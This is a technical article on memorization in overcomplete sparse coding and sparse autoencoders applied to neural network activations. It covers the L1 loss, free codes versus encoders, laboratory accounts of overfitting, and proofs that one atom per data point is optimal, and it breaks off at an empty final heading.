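# Memorization in overcomplete sparse coding of neural activations

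## Sparse coding, free codes and encoders

Sparse coding describes each item in a dataset as a combination of a few elements from a shared, learned set. Interpretability researchers use it to look for reusable features inside neural networks. If the set is large enough and each item's combination can be chosen freely, the method can score perfectly by storing the items themselves, which explains nothing about the network.

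The items are activations. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers, its activation, for every input (in a language model, for every token, meaning a word or part of a word). The vector's length is its dimension, d. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) analysed a small language model in which d was 512. Each entry in the vector is the output of one neuron, but interpreting the entries one at a time works badly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text.

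### Superposition and overcomplete dictionaries

Superposition is one proposed explanation for such mixed neurons. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A feature is a property of the input, such as mentioning a dog. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more than d features, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up traces of others.

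Sparsity makes the overlap between feature directions tolerable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, with strength t, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and replacing negative numbers with zero recovers the true strengths exactly. If all three are present with equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no procedure can distinguish this case from one in which no features are present. Their second example stores two independent features on a single line with opposite signs. Recovery fails only when both are present, which happens in one input in 10,000 if each feature occurs in one input in 100.

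If a network represents more than d features in d dimensions, a method that returns at most d directions cannot give every feature its own. That rules out principal component analysis and most of its classical relatives. The alternative is an overcomplete dictionary, a learned set of m directions, called atoms, with m greater than d. The superposition argument supports making m larger than d but does not determine how much larger. Nobody knows the true number of features in a trained network, so the researcher has to choose m. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 atoms on their 512-dimensional activations. Shi and colleagues caution that adding atoms supplies more candidate directions but does not show that they are the network's own.

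### The loss

Call an activation x and collect the atoms a₁, …, aₘ as the columns of a matrix D. The model is

x ≈ Dc = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₘaₘ

where c, the code, is a list of m coefficients, most of them zero. An overcomplete dictionary generally offers infinitely many codes that rebuild x equally well, so the method needs a rule for preferring sparse ones. The usual rule is to minimise, summed over all N activations in the training set,

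‖x − Dc‖² + λ‖c‖₁, with every atom of length 1.

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and the positive number λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) traces this formulation to the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who applied it to small patches of natural images in 1996.

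Counting the nonzero coefficients measures sparsity more directly than adding up their sizes. But finding the best code with a limited number of nonzero coefficients is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The L1 version is convex in c for a given dictionary, so every local minimum is also a global minimum, and a solver can reach it by steadily reducing the objective.

As a small example, suppose d = 3 and m = 4. The first three atoms are the coordinate directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the fourth is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which also has length 1, and the activation is x = (3, 2, 1). The code (3, 2, 1, 0) rebuilds x exactly with three atoms and an L1 sum of 6. The code (1, 0, 0, 3) also rebuilds it exactly, but with two atoms and an L1 sum of 4, so its penalty is lower. With λ = 0.1 its loss is 0.4. The true minimum is slightly lower, about 0.397, at the code (0.97,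 0, 0, 2.97). This code uses the same two atoms with slightly smaller coefficients, a known side effect of the L1 penalty called shrinkage.

### Why the atoms need a fixed length

Without the condition on length, the penalty would do nothing. Doubling the length of both atoms in the example and halving their coefficients, to 0.5 and 1.5, reduces the L1 sum from 4 to 2, but the rebuilt activation is the same and the code is no sparser. With atoms a thousand times their original length and coefficients reduced to match, the sum falls to 0.004. *Dictionary Learning with Almost Sure Error Constraints* (2019) concludes that arbitrarily long atoms make the objective arbitrarily small and the whole problem trivial.

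Some formulations require atoms to have length exactly 1, and others require length at most 1. *Dictionary Identification* (2009) points out that the two have the same optimum under the L1 penalty, because stretching a shorter atom to length 1 and shrinking its coefficients to match lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* that the problem carries over to neural network versions of the method. There are several remedies besides fixing the length of the atoms. One is a separate penalty on large decoder weights. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) instead multiplies each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the penalty unchanged. A third option is to limit the number of nonzero coefficients. Mairal and colleagues note that rescaling does not affect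 such a limit, since half of a nonzero coefficient is still nonzero. Unit length is then only a convention, but it makes atoms easier to compare.

### Free codes

The loss does not specify how to obtain c. One option is to solve a separate minimisation problem for every activation. This yields free codes, which are linked to each other only through the shared dictionary. Training then has two sets of unknowns, the dictionary and the N codes. The loss is convex in either set when the other is fixed, but not in both together, so the standard procedure alternates between solving for the codes with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the codes fixed. This procedure is not generally guaranteed to reach the best overall solution, although Mairal and colleagues report finding it very reliable on images.

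Three classical algorithms supply the pieces:

- Matching pursuit builds a code greedily, by picking the atom that best matches what is still unexplained, subtracting its contribution, and repeating.
- The method of optimal directions (MOD) updates the whole dictionary at once, by least squares against the current codes.
- K-SVD updates one atom at a time, together with the coefficients that use it, through a singular value decomposition of what the other atoms leave over.

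MOD and K-SVD pursue the same cost and give similar results, according to *Dictionary Optimization for Block-Sparse Representations* (2010), with K-SVD converging faster.

On the example, matching pursuit first picks the fourth atom, with a coefficient of 3.67, because that atom has the largest inner product with x. It then picks the first atom, with a coefficient of 0.56. Stopping there leaves a squared error of about 0.25. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant, recomputes the coefficients of all the selected atoms after each pick. It selects the same two atoms, corrects their coefficients to 3 and 1, and leaves no error.

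Researchers still apply this old method to current networks. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (October 2026) trained dictionaries with free codes on activations from vision and language models. For each activation they run FISTA, an algorithm that repeatedly takes a gradient step to reduce the squared error, subtracts a fixed amount from every coefficient, and sets any negative results to zero. Before each dictionary update, they refit the nonzero coefficients without the sparsity penalty to undo the shrinkage. They also penalize atoms that are active together and point in similar directions, because free codes alone don't prevent several atoms from drifting towards the same direction.

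### Encoders

The other answer is to learn one simple function, a constrained encoder, and apply it to every activation:

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix with a row for each atom, b is a list of m offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b and D together by gradient descent on the same squared error and L1 penalty. The encoder and dictionary together form a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Most versions also add a learned offset vector to the reconstruction, and Bricken and colleagues subtract the same offset from the input first. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still gives almost the same basic formula, but leaves the choice of nonlinearity open. A common alternative to ReLU is TopK, which keeps the k largest values for each activation and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no L1 penalty.

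The two approaches differ greatly in how many adjustable numbers they have. For 4,096 atoms in 512 dimensions, the encoder's W and b hold about 2.1 million numbers, however many activations there are. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations. Free codes for the same data would have about 33 trillion coefficients, nearly all of them zero, but each could be chosen separately.

The price of the encoder shows up in the small example. Take the atoms themselves as the rows of W and set every offset to −2. The inner products of x with the four atoms are 3, 2, 1 and 3.67, so the encoder returns (1, 0, 0, 1.67). It has found the right two atoms, but the fourth coefficient is far too small and the squared error is 1.78 instead of zero. Different weights would code this activation exactly, but every other activation then has to pass through those weights too. (Bricken and colleagues do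 let W differ from the atoms, and found that training tilts the encoder's rows for similar atoms apart, which reduces confusion between them.)

For a given dictionary, an encoder can at best match the loss of free codes, because the free code is by definition the code with the lowest loss for that activation. The shortfall is called the amortisation gap, where "amortised" means that one learned function replaces many separate optimisations. Bricken and colleagues describe their encoder as a linear, amortised approximation to stronger sparse coding algorithms. They still preferred it, partly for its scale and partly because they distrusted what the stronger algorithms would find.

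### The standard scores

Four measurements recur in this literature. Reconstruction error is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² between an activation and its rebuilt version x̂, averaged over data points. Its size depends on the units of the activations, so many papers report variance explained, or R², instead:

R² = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than answering x̄ every time. Shi and colleagues use the same kind of ratio for a different quantity, how well a decoder recovers the value of a known feature. The two are easy to confuse. Anyone can compute the first from activations alone, while the second requires knowing what the features are.

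L0 is the number of nonzero coefficients in a code, usually averaged over data points. It is 2 for the better code in the example and 3 for the worse one. A smaller λ lets a code use more atoms, which raises L0 and lowers reconstruction error, so neither number is very informative without the other. An experiment by Choi and colleagues gives a sense of typical values. Their artificial activations had dimension 768, and each combined about 60 of 3,072 atoms. A ReLU SAE with 3,072 atoms used 67.4 of them on average and explained 66% of the variance. A TopK SAE with k set to 60 explained 81%.

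Held-out data are activations not used to learn the dictionary. Mairal and colleagues distinguish the average loss on the training set from the expected loss on new data, and warn that minimising the first exactly, for a fixed N, may lead to overfitting. The danger was modest in the settings they had in mind. Storing every example takes roughly one atom per example, whereas a typical image dictionary had 256 atoms and more than 100,000 training patches, or about 400 patches per atom. Even the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues had some 61,000 activations per atom.

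What a held-out test measures depends on how the codes are computed. With an SAE, the researcher freezes D, W and b and runs new activations through them, so the test covers both the dictionary and the encoder. With free codes, only D is frozen, and each new activation's code is optimised to fit that same activation. Held-out reconstruction error is then hard to interpret without L0. The four atoms in the example can reconstruct any activation of three numbers exactly, seen or unseen, if the code may use three of them.

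## What laboratories reported about overfitting

Researchers who chose sparse autoencoders over free codes in 2022 and 2023 gave three reasons. The first was that free codes overfit, fitting chance patterns in the training activations. The second was that free codes might be "too strong" and find features that are present in the activations but that the network cannot access. The third was the amount of computation needed to find free codes for billions of activations.

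These three reasons are independent. More training data should reduce overfitting, but it would not remove features that the network cannot read, and it makes the cost problem worse. A dictionary could also pass every held-out test and still contain features that the network never uses. The claim about overfitting has the least published evidence of the three.

### A simple method and a question about noise

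Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published an interim report on sparse autoencoders in December 2022, from a project at the company Conjecture. They chose the method because it was among the simplest and most scalable sparse coding algorithms. They did not criticize the alternatives for overfitting.

Their main test used artificial activations built from 512 known random directions in 256 dimensions. They combined about five directions for each data point and trained autoencoders on the results. To score a dictionary, they found the learned atom closest to each true direction, measured the cosine similarity between the two (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), and averaged these values. With a suitable L1 penalty, the autoencoder recovered almost all of the directions, even when the dictionary had up to eight times as many atoms as it needed. This slightly surprised them,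 because they had thought an autoencoder might reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions.

The results on a real network were much less clear. Sharkey and his coauthors trained a language model with 31 million parameters and fitted dictionaries of up to 102,400 atoms to its activations. When they compared dictionaries of different sizes, the average similarity never rose above about 0.4, so the dictionaries mostly contained different atoms.

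A reader then asked whether the losses for the language model came from training data or test data. The reader expected activations to be noisy, and thought an autoencoder could use many sparse atoms to fit the noise unless the data points vastly outnumbered the parameters. The reply confirmed that they were training losses and expressed a strong suspicion that too little data had caused some of the problems. The training runs used about 15 million stored activations, or about 146 per atom for the largest dictionary, compared with about 61,000 per atom for the largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues.

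The same reader proposed, as a control, running the method on data that clearly has few features, such as a dozen clusters or random points in a square, to see whether it finds many anyway. The reply was favorable but included no results.

This part of the exchange was about possible overfitting in autoencoders and did not mention free codes. The proposed cause was too little data. In *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides on work from January and February 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge moved to a much smaller language model, whose main activation vector had 16 numbers instead of 256. Some of the atoms they sampled had an obvious meaning, such as commas after numbers or units of time and distance, while several others seemed to respond to unrelated things. Their planned next steps included training on even more data and combining similar features from different autoencoders.

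### Anthropic's worries in May 2023

Meanwhile, Anthropic, the AI company where Bricken and colleagues work, was trying classical dictionary learning. "Dictionary Learning Worries", a short note by Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, described it as the team's top contender for getting features out of superposition. The note appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, which collects preliminary findings and ideas.

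Henighan and Olah accepted that dictionary learning offers well-established tools if activations really are sparse combinations of fixed directions. They worried that interpretability researchers might want to solve a subtly different problem, in at least two major ways. They concluded that all their concerns were reasons to prefer the kind of autoencoder that Sharkey and his coauthors had used over "a full-blown dictionary learning setup".

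They saw "only finding true features" as the autoencoder's advantage. A false feature found by the alternative method might be an accident of the training sample, which would be overfitting, or a real regularity in the activations that the network doesn't use, which no amount of data would remove. The phrase alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone had observed overfitting, let alone a dictionary that stored its training data.

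Henighan and Olah also saw a significant reason to prefer the classical methods. They had found sparse autoencoders "more fragile and sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings a researcher fixes before training. They hoped for an approach that combined the autoencoder's advantages with the consistent training of dictionary learning.

Other experiments from the period showed similar fragility. Sharkey and colleagues found that larger dictionaries needed larger L1 penalties, so they had to search over both settings at once. They could check their choice against the true directions in artificial data, but they could not tell whether they had found the right settings for the language model. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset atoms that had stopped firing during training, but the resets caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resetting too often made training diverge.

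Autoencoders also had a mixed record of finding only true features. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues described a cluster of atoms in some of their autoencoders that fired on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none were interpretable. The researchers thought the cluster was an artifact of training the autoencoder rather than a property of the network. It may be unrelated to overfitting, but it shows that a constrained encoder can produce spurious atoms of its own.

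The May 2023 collection also contains a small success for free codes. To test a measure they called "total information", Bricken and several colleagues generated artificial activations in 32 dimensions from a known number of sparse factors. They then learned dictionaries of various sizes, essentially by the method of optimal directions with free codes. The learned atoms matched the true ones best when the dictionary had the correct number of atoms. So free codes could find the right answer on artificial data that suited the model, at least at the right dictionary size. Anthropic asked readers to treat everything in the collection like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

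### "Significant issues with overfitting"

In the introduction to *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken and colleagues listed three strategies for dealing with superposition: building networks without it, applying dictionary learning to an ordinary network, and combining the two. They wrote explicitly that they had come to believe the first was insufficient and that standard dictionary learning methods "had significant issues with overfitting". They went on to use a sparse autoencoder, which they called a weak dictionary learning algorithm.

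That half-sentence is the entire claim about overfitting. Bricken and colleagues gave no figure for it and did not name the algorithm, the dataset, the dictionary size or the test that revealed the problem. They gave the other abandoned strategy its own section, with a worked counterexample in which a network has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, exactly one of which is present at a time. The loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours a neuron that responds to two features. A reader can check this argument line by line, unlike the remark about overfitting.

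It is unclear what Bricken and colleagues meant by "overfitting". In most of machine learning, the word means that a model does better on its training data than on new data, and the standard evidence is a gap between the two losses. They wrote elsewhere in the paper that they had looked for a measure as convenient as test loss to judge their dictionaries and had found nothing satisfactory. They may have seen an ordinary gap in reconstruction error, atoms that fitted noise, or atoms that looked like individual training examples. Only the last of these would be memorization in the sense of one atom per data point, and nothing in their wording indicates that they meant it in particular.

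According to the paper's contribution statement, many of its authors had applied both traditional dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders to toy problems and to small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These experiments "clarified challenges with traditional dictionary learning". The overfitting claim probably came from this work, and therefore from small datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training images, while the autoencoders in the paper saw 8 billion activations. Comparing free codes on MNIST with an encoder on those activations would change both the method and the amount of data, the latter by a factor of more than 100,000, so it could not show which change had stopped the overfitting.

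### Strength and scale

Later in the same paper, Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing the autoencoder, and neither was overfitting.

The first argument for autoencoders was that they can readily handle very large datasets, which the authors thought necessary for finding the features of a model trained on a large and varied body of text. They also found that more training data made features subjectively sharper and easier to interpret. The argument from scale would apply even if free codes gave better answers, because a researcher with a fixed budget could compute them for fewer activations.

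A large dataset gives an autoencoder less opportunity to memorize, however. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages of text, which gave them 10 billion activations. They trained for a million steps on 8,192 activations at a time and never repeated one, so the loss on each new batch is close to a held-out loss. The match isn't perfect, because earlier batches contain other tokens from the same passages. The reader's question to Sharkey and his coauthors about training losses therefore matters much less here. Bricken and colleagues reported that avoiding repetition was important for the best results. They did not attribute this to overfitting, but they listed repeated passes over the same data among the things that affect how many atoms stop firing.

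Bricken and colleagues' second reason was that iterative methods might be "too strong". Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, and they were certain that a neural network does not solve this problem internally. An iterative solver might therefore extract features that later layers of the network could not recover. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, which closely resembles the layers of a language model, so they expected it to recover features about as well as the network does.

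Theoretical results reviewed by Shi and colleagues suggest how large the difference in strength can be. When k features are active at once, a single linear map that can read back every such combination needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly with the square of k. Sparse optimisation can succeed with a number proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 60 simultaneous features would need about 3,600 dimensions for the linear map and 60 for the solver. A ReLU layer can do better than a linear map in some cases, so the gap for a real network may be smaller.

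The worry that a method is "too strong" concerns real structure in the data. Such a method would find the same unreadable features again in fresh data, and held-out reconstruction would look excellent. The passage in Bricken and colleagues to cite for the view that free codes memorize is therefore the half-sentence in their introduction, because their longer argument is about real structure.

One part of their autoencoder training does turn data points into atoms. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they looked for atoms that had not fired during the previous 12,500 steps. For each one, they picked an activation from a random set of 819,200, favouring those that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, scaled it to length 1 and made it the new atom. At first, this atom is exactly what a memorizing dictionary would contain, but it can move away from that activation during the roughly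 900,000 training steps that remain. Its encoder weights also start small, so it initially fires weakly and only for similar activations.

### Dictionaries as large as the dataset

Anthropic came closest to describing one atom per data point in a later account of the digit experiments, in *Circuits Updates* (2024). Adam Jermyn and colleagues had applied various dictionary learning algorithms to networks with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The atoms often looked interpretable. Each tended to match one digit, and usually several atoms matched slightly different ways of drawing the same digit, as if the network compared each image with a set of templates. Jermyn's team saw no atoms for parts of digits, such as loops or edges.

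The researchers could achieve low reconstruction error only with a large number of active atoms per example or "enormous numbers of features (comparable to the dataset size)". If they used the whole MNIST training set, a dictionary of comparable size would have nearly a thousand atoms per neuron even in their widest layers. They had also hoped to find a point beyond which extra atoms helped little, which would have suggested a true number of features, but they found none. They were left unsure whether they had found features of the network or just clusters of similar data points.

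This resembles memorization. In the limit, as templates become more numerous and specific, each image has its own template, selected by a one-hot code. Jermyn and colleagues did not report reaching that limit or say that any atom coincided with a training example, and they did not use the word "overfitting" in their account of these experiments. They also did not single out free codes as the cause, since they described the results of a variety of algorithms together, and the team's early work on small MNIST networks had included autoencoders.

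The need for so many atoms could also arise without overfitting. Handwriting varies continuously in slant, thickness and proportion. If activations vary in the same way, a method that rebuilds each one from very few atoms needs a great many atoms in total to be accurate, for new images as well as old ones. It is hard to distinguish this from overfitting without a held-out comparison.

The paper's most compelling evidence that the features were real has a similar weakness. Multiplying an atom by the network's output weights gave a result that favoured the digit the atom seemed to represent. A dictionary that memorized activations from the last hidden layer would usually pass this test too. Suppose an atom is the stored activation of an image that the network correctly classified as a 0. Multiplying it by the output weights repeats the calculation that led the network to answer 0, apart from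 any fixed offsets in the output layer. The test therefore shows that an atom is related to the network's output, but not whether it is a general template or a stored example.

### What later surveys repeated

By 2026 the arguments about strength and scale had appeared in the survey literature. Shi and colleagues repeat the argument about strength when they explain the encoder's design. They attribute it to a 2024 paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, which followed Bricken and colleagues in arguing that the network might be unable to use a representation if reading it requires an iterative solver. They add that Rajamanoharan and colleagues left the empirical test of this argument open. This part of the survey does not mention overfitting.

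Shi and colleagues also point out that a ReLU encoder treats each coefficient separately after the linear map, whereas TopK has to compare the coefficients to decide which to keep. TopK is still far simpler than an iterative solver, but it resembles an ordinary network layer less closely than the ReLU encoder that Bricken and colleagues' argument relied on.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, presents sparse autoencoders as a modern algorithm for the old problem of sparse dictionary learning and states that computing free codes "does not scale to modern language models". It gives no estimate of the compute required or the size at which free codes become impractical. Choi and colleagues had trained dictionaries with free codes on language model activations only a month earlier, so the method can run on such data, though how many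 activations it can practically process depends on the solver and the hardware.

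## Proof that one atom per data point is optimal

The laboratory accounts did not settle whether free codes store training examples. A short proof shows that, for any dataset, the best-scoring solution does store them if the dictionary can have as many atoms as the dataset has points.

Suppose x₁, …, x_N are nonzero activations, and the dictionary has one atom aᵢ = xᵢ/‖xᵢ‖ for each. The code for xᵢ has ‖xᵢ‖ in position i and zeros everywhere else. This code reconstructs xᵢ exactly, so the reconstruction error is 0, R² is 1 and L0 is 1. The error cannot be lower, and no dictionary can reach zero error with a lower L0, because a code with no nonzero coefficients reconstructs only the zero vector. The scores are the same if the activations are random noise.

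*On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (Tillmann, 2014) shows that finding the dictionary that gives the sparsest exact codes is NP-hard, even with only as many atoms as dimensions. It also mentions this construction, which makes the task trivial once the number of atoms may reach the number of training examples, since the examples themselves can serve as the dictionary. The same holds if the codes may leave a small error, or if the goal is to minimise the error with at most k atoms per example. Tillmann considered requiring fewer atoms than examples hardly restrictive, because training sets are usually very large.

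### The same optimum under the L1 penalty

The usual loss penalizes the L1 sum instead of L0, so it needs its own proof. For one activation x with reconstruction x̂ = Dc, write the loss as

‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ‖c‖₁.

The weight is 2λ instead of λ only to keep the formulas short. Let r be the length of x and s the length of x̂.

The proof rests on the triangle inequality: the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. The reconstruction is a sum of vectors cⱼaⱼ, and each has length |cⱼ| because every atom has length 1. Therefore

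s = ‖c₁a₁ + … + cₘaₘ‖ ≤ |c₁| + … + |cₘ| = ‖c‖₁,

and the penalty is at least 2λs, whatever the dictionary contains.

The triangle inequality also limits how small the error can be. Since x is the sum of x̂ and the leftover x − x̂, the leftover has length at least r − s. A reconstruction longer than x only raises the penalty, so it is enough to consider s between 0 and r. There,

loss ≥ (r − s)² + 2λs.

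The right-hand side is a parabola in s with its minimum at s = r − λ. If r ≥ λ, its value there is λ² + 2λ(r − λ) = 2λr − λ². If r < λ, the best choice is s = 0, an empty code with loss r².

A single atom, x/r with coefficient r − λ, is enough to reach this bound. The reconstruction points in the same direction as x and is shorter by λ, so the squared error is λ² and the penalty is 2λ(r − λ), which add up to 2λr − λ². A memorizing dictionary has such an atom for every data point, so it reaches the bound for all N of them. No dictionary of any size can therefore have a lower total training loss.

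The dictionary with one atom per data point is also essentially the only optimal one. The triangle inequality becomes an equality only when all the vectors being added point the same way. So for each data point longer than λ, every optimal dictionary must contain an atom that points in the same direction (or in the opposite direction, if coefficients may be negative). Two optimal dictionaries can differ only in flipped signs, duplicate atoms and atoms that no code uses.

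Raising the penalty λ shortens the reconstructions and leaves more of the shortest activations with an empty code, but each remaining activation still has its own atom. The lower bound also applies when an encoder computes the codes, although the encoder may be unable to reach it.

In the earlier example, with four atoms and a penalty weight of 0.1, the lowest possible loss for the activation (3, 2, 1) was about 0.397. Adding an atom along (3, 2, 1) lowers it to about 0.372.

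### Three data points in a plane

Suppose a network has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a researcher records three activations: (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1). The two true atoms rebuild all three activations exactly. Three memorized atoms, which are roughly (0.71, 0.71), (0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, 0.45), also rebuild them exactly.

| Activation | L1 with the true atoms | L1 with memorized atoms |
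|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 2.24 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 2.24 |
| Total | 8 | 5.89 |

Every activation has an L0 of 2 with the true atoms and 1 with the memorized ones. With λ = 0.1 and the best codes for each dictionary, the total loss is 1.54 for the true atoms and about 1.15 for the memorized ones. The lower-loss dictionary contains three mixtures of the generating directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but neither direction itself.

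The memorizing dictionary has one more atom than the true one, but the extra atom does not explain its lower L1. Keeping the two true atoms and adding a third along the diagonal reduces the total L1 to 6.24, which is still above the memorizing dictionary's 5.89.

The example exaggerates the role of memorization, though. Two atoms along (1, 2) and (2, 1) already give a total L1 of 5.96, so the true pair is not optimal even among dictionaries of two atoms. This happens because both features are present in every activation.

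Adding the activations (5, 0) and (0, 5) gives the true pair a lower total than the pair along (1, 2) and (2, 1), 18 against about 28.3. Five memorized atoms, however, have an even lower total of 15.89. This larger dictionary contains both true directions, but nothing in the loss distinguishes them from the three mixtures.

### Dictionaries of unrestricted size

Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008) reached this result in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* while investigating whether removing the limit on the number of atoms would make dictionary learning convex.

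Any set of reconstructions has a smallest penalty, taken over all the dictionaries and codes that produce it. Bach and his coauthors proved that, as the number of atoms grows without limit, this smallest penalty becomes a norm on the matrix of reconstructions, which makes the problem convex in the reconstructions. With an L1 penalty on the codes and ordinary length for the atoms, the norm is the sum of the lengths of the reconstructions, which is the triangle-inequality bound added up over the dataset. The closed-form solution shortens every data point by a fixed amount and sets to zero any that are shorter than that amount. Its atoms are copies of data points, and each code has one nonzero coefficient. Bach and his coauthors called these "trivial dictionary solutions".

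Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2011), in *Convex Sparse Coding, Subspace Learning, and Semi-Supervised Extensions*, extended the result to any convex measure of reconstruction error. Replacing all the atoms that form a reconstruction x̂ with a single atom along x̂ leaves the reconstruction unchanged and cannot increase the L1 sum. They said the resulting dictionary "memorizes the (normalized) observations", and called this an inherent weakness of the L1 penalty that few people seemed to appreciate. The optimum was still one atom per example when they required the codes to predict labels as well as reconstruct the data.

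The weakness arises because the L1 penalty does not penalize having more atoms. Suppose four data points each need a coefficient of 1. The L1 sum is 4 whether they share one atom or have one each. If we instead take the L2 norm of each atom's coefficients and add these norms over all atoms, the total is 2 for one shared atom and 4 for four separate atoms.

Bach and colleagues proposed mixing the two penalties, since the second one alone leads to few atoms but dense codes. They tested the mixture on artificial data with added noise, measuring how well each method recovered the noise-free data compared with a singular value decomposition. In the sparsest cases with small dictionaries, limiting the number of atoms worked better than penalizing extra atoms. For example, when 10 atoms in 20 dimensions generated 200 data points, with two atoms in each, ordinary dictionary learning with a limited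 number of atoms reduced the squared error by 45.5%, while the better of two versions of the new method reduced it by 16.4%. With eight atoms in each data point, the ordinary method usually did worse than the singular value decomposition, and the new method roughly matched it.

### Counting rays instead of points

The memorizing dictionary often needs fewer than N atoms. The activations (1, 2) and (2, 4) point in the same direction, so one atom can represent both, with coefficients of about 2.24 and 4.47. The dictionary needs one atom for each distinct ray, or half-line from the origin, that passes through a data point longer than λ. If coefficients may be negative, two opposite rays can share an atom. Exact repeats occur in language models because identical text up to a given token produces identical activations. Otherwise, with any continuous noise in the data, two activations almost never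 lie on the same ray, so the number of atoms needed is close to N.

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) works out how the number of atoms changes when a model with free, nonnegative codes includes a bias b, the learned offset in the reconstruction. The codes then only have to reconstruct x − b, so the rays start at b instead of the origin. Data points within λ of b need no atom.

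A well-placed bias can reduce the number of rays. The points (1, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3) lie on three different rays from the origin. If the bias is (1, 2), the first and last points lie on two opposite rays from it, and the middle point is the bias itself.

However, the best bias does not always give the fewest rays. For a memorizing dictionary and a very small λ, the loss is approximately 2λ times the total distance from b to the data points. The optimal b is therefore their geometric median, the point that minimizes this total. For larger λ, points within λ of b contribute their squared distance to the loss instead.

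The three-point example shows both effects. With the bias at (1, 1), the activation (1, 1) needs no atom and the other two lie along the axes from the bias, so the memorizing dictionary is exactly the pair of true atoms, with a total L1 of 2. Moving the bias to the geometric median of the three activations, about (1.21, 1.21), lowers the total to 1.93 but requires three atoms. The L1 optimum therefore misses the true atoms, though its total is only slightly lower. The bias at (1, 1) gives fewer nonzero coefficients, two instead of three.

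Dorrell also fully solves the case of one-dimensional activations. The geometric median is then the ordinary median, and for small λ there are at most two rays, one on each side. If more than half the data points have the lowest or highest value, that value is the median and one atom is enough. Otherwise the optimum has two atoms pointing in opposite directions. Dorrell uses this to explain why researchers had found opposite pairs of frequently active atoms in SAEs trained on Gemma 2, a Google language model.

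Dorrell confirmed the count in a small two-dimensional experiment, training a dictionary of 30 atoms on data points arranged in a cross. The geometric median fell in the middle of the cross, four atoms became active, one for each arm, and the other 26 stayed unused. Here the global optimum also describes the data sensibly, because the points lie along four rays. If noise moved each point slightly off its arm, every point farther than λ from the centre would have its own ray, and the optimum would again be one atom per point.

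### The wide convex limit

Training may still settle in a local minimum, where no small change lowers the loss but a very different solution would. Dorrell gives a size beyond which a rewritten version of the problem has no such minima.

The rewriting first solves for the best dictionary given the codes, which removes the dictionary from the problem. The loss then depends on the codes only through Q, the N × N matrix of inner products between the codes of each pair of data points, and it is convex in Q. Only the limit on the number of atoms, m, can still make the problem non-convex, because codes with too few atoms can't produce every possible Q. N(N+1)/2 atoms are enough for non-negative codes to produce every Q they could produce with any number of atoms. If m is at least that large, the limit has no effect and every local minimum in Q is a global one.

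This number is far larger than the number of atoms needed to memorize. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, N(N+1)/2 is about 1.8 billion, while memorizing them takes at most 60,000 atoms. Dorrell calls such wide dictionaries unrealistic and notes that checking whether a table is a valid Q is NP-hard. The guarantee also concerns Q, while practical algorithms adjust the dictionary and the codes. Bach and colleagues had warned that, for their version of the problem, local minima may remain in the dictionary and codes no matter how many atoms there are.

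A more practical result is a test for global optimality that works at any dictionary size. A locally optimal solution is globally optimal if no data point has a residual, x − x̂, longer than λ. If an activation has a residual e longer than λ, adding an atom that points along e and is used only for that activation lowers the training loss. Giving the atom a small coefficient t lowers the squared error by 2t‖e‖ − t² and raises the penalty by 2λt. Because ‖e‖ > λ, the loss falls when t is small enough.

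Bradley and Bagnell (2012), in *Convex Coding*, built an algorithm that adds atoms one at a time in this way. They allowed any vector of length 1 as an atom and derived the best one to add next. With a squared L1 penalty, the best atom is the residual of the worst-reconstructed example, scaled to length 1. Before any atoms are added, each example is its own residual, so the first atom is a scaled copy of the longest data point. Later atoms copy the residuals of other single examples. For their image experiments, Bradley and Bagnell added a penalty that favors sharing atoms between examples, much like the mixed penalty that Bach and his coauthors developed independently.

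### Ever finer features

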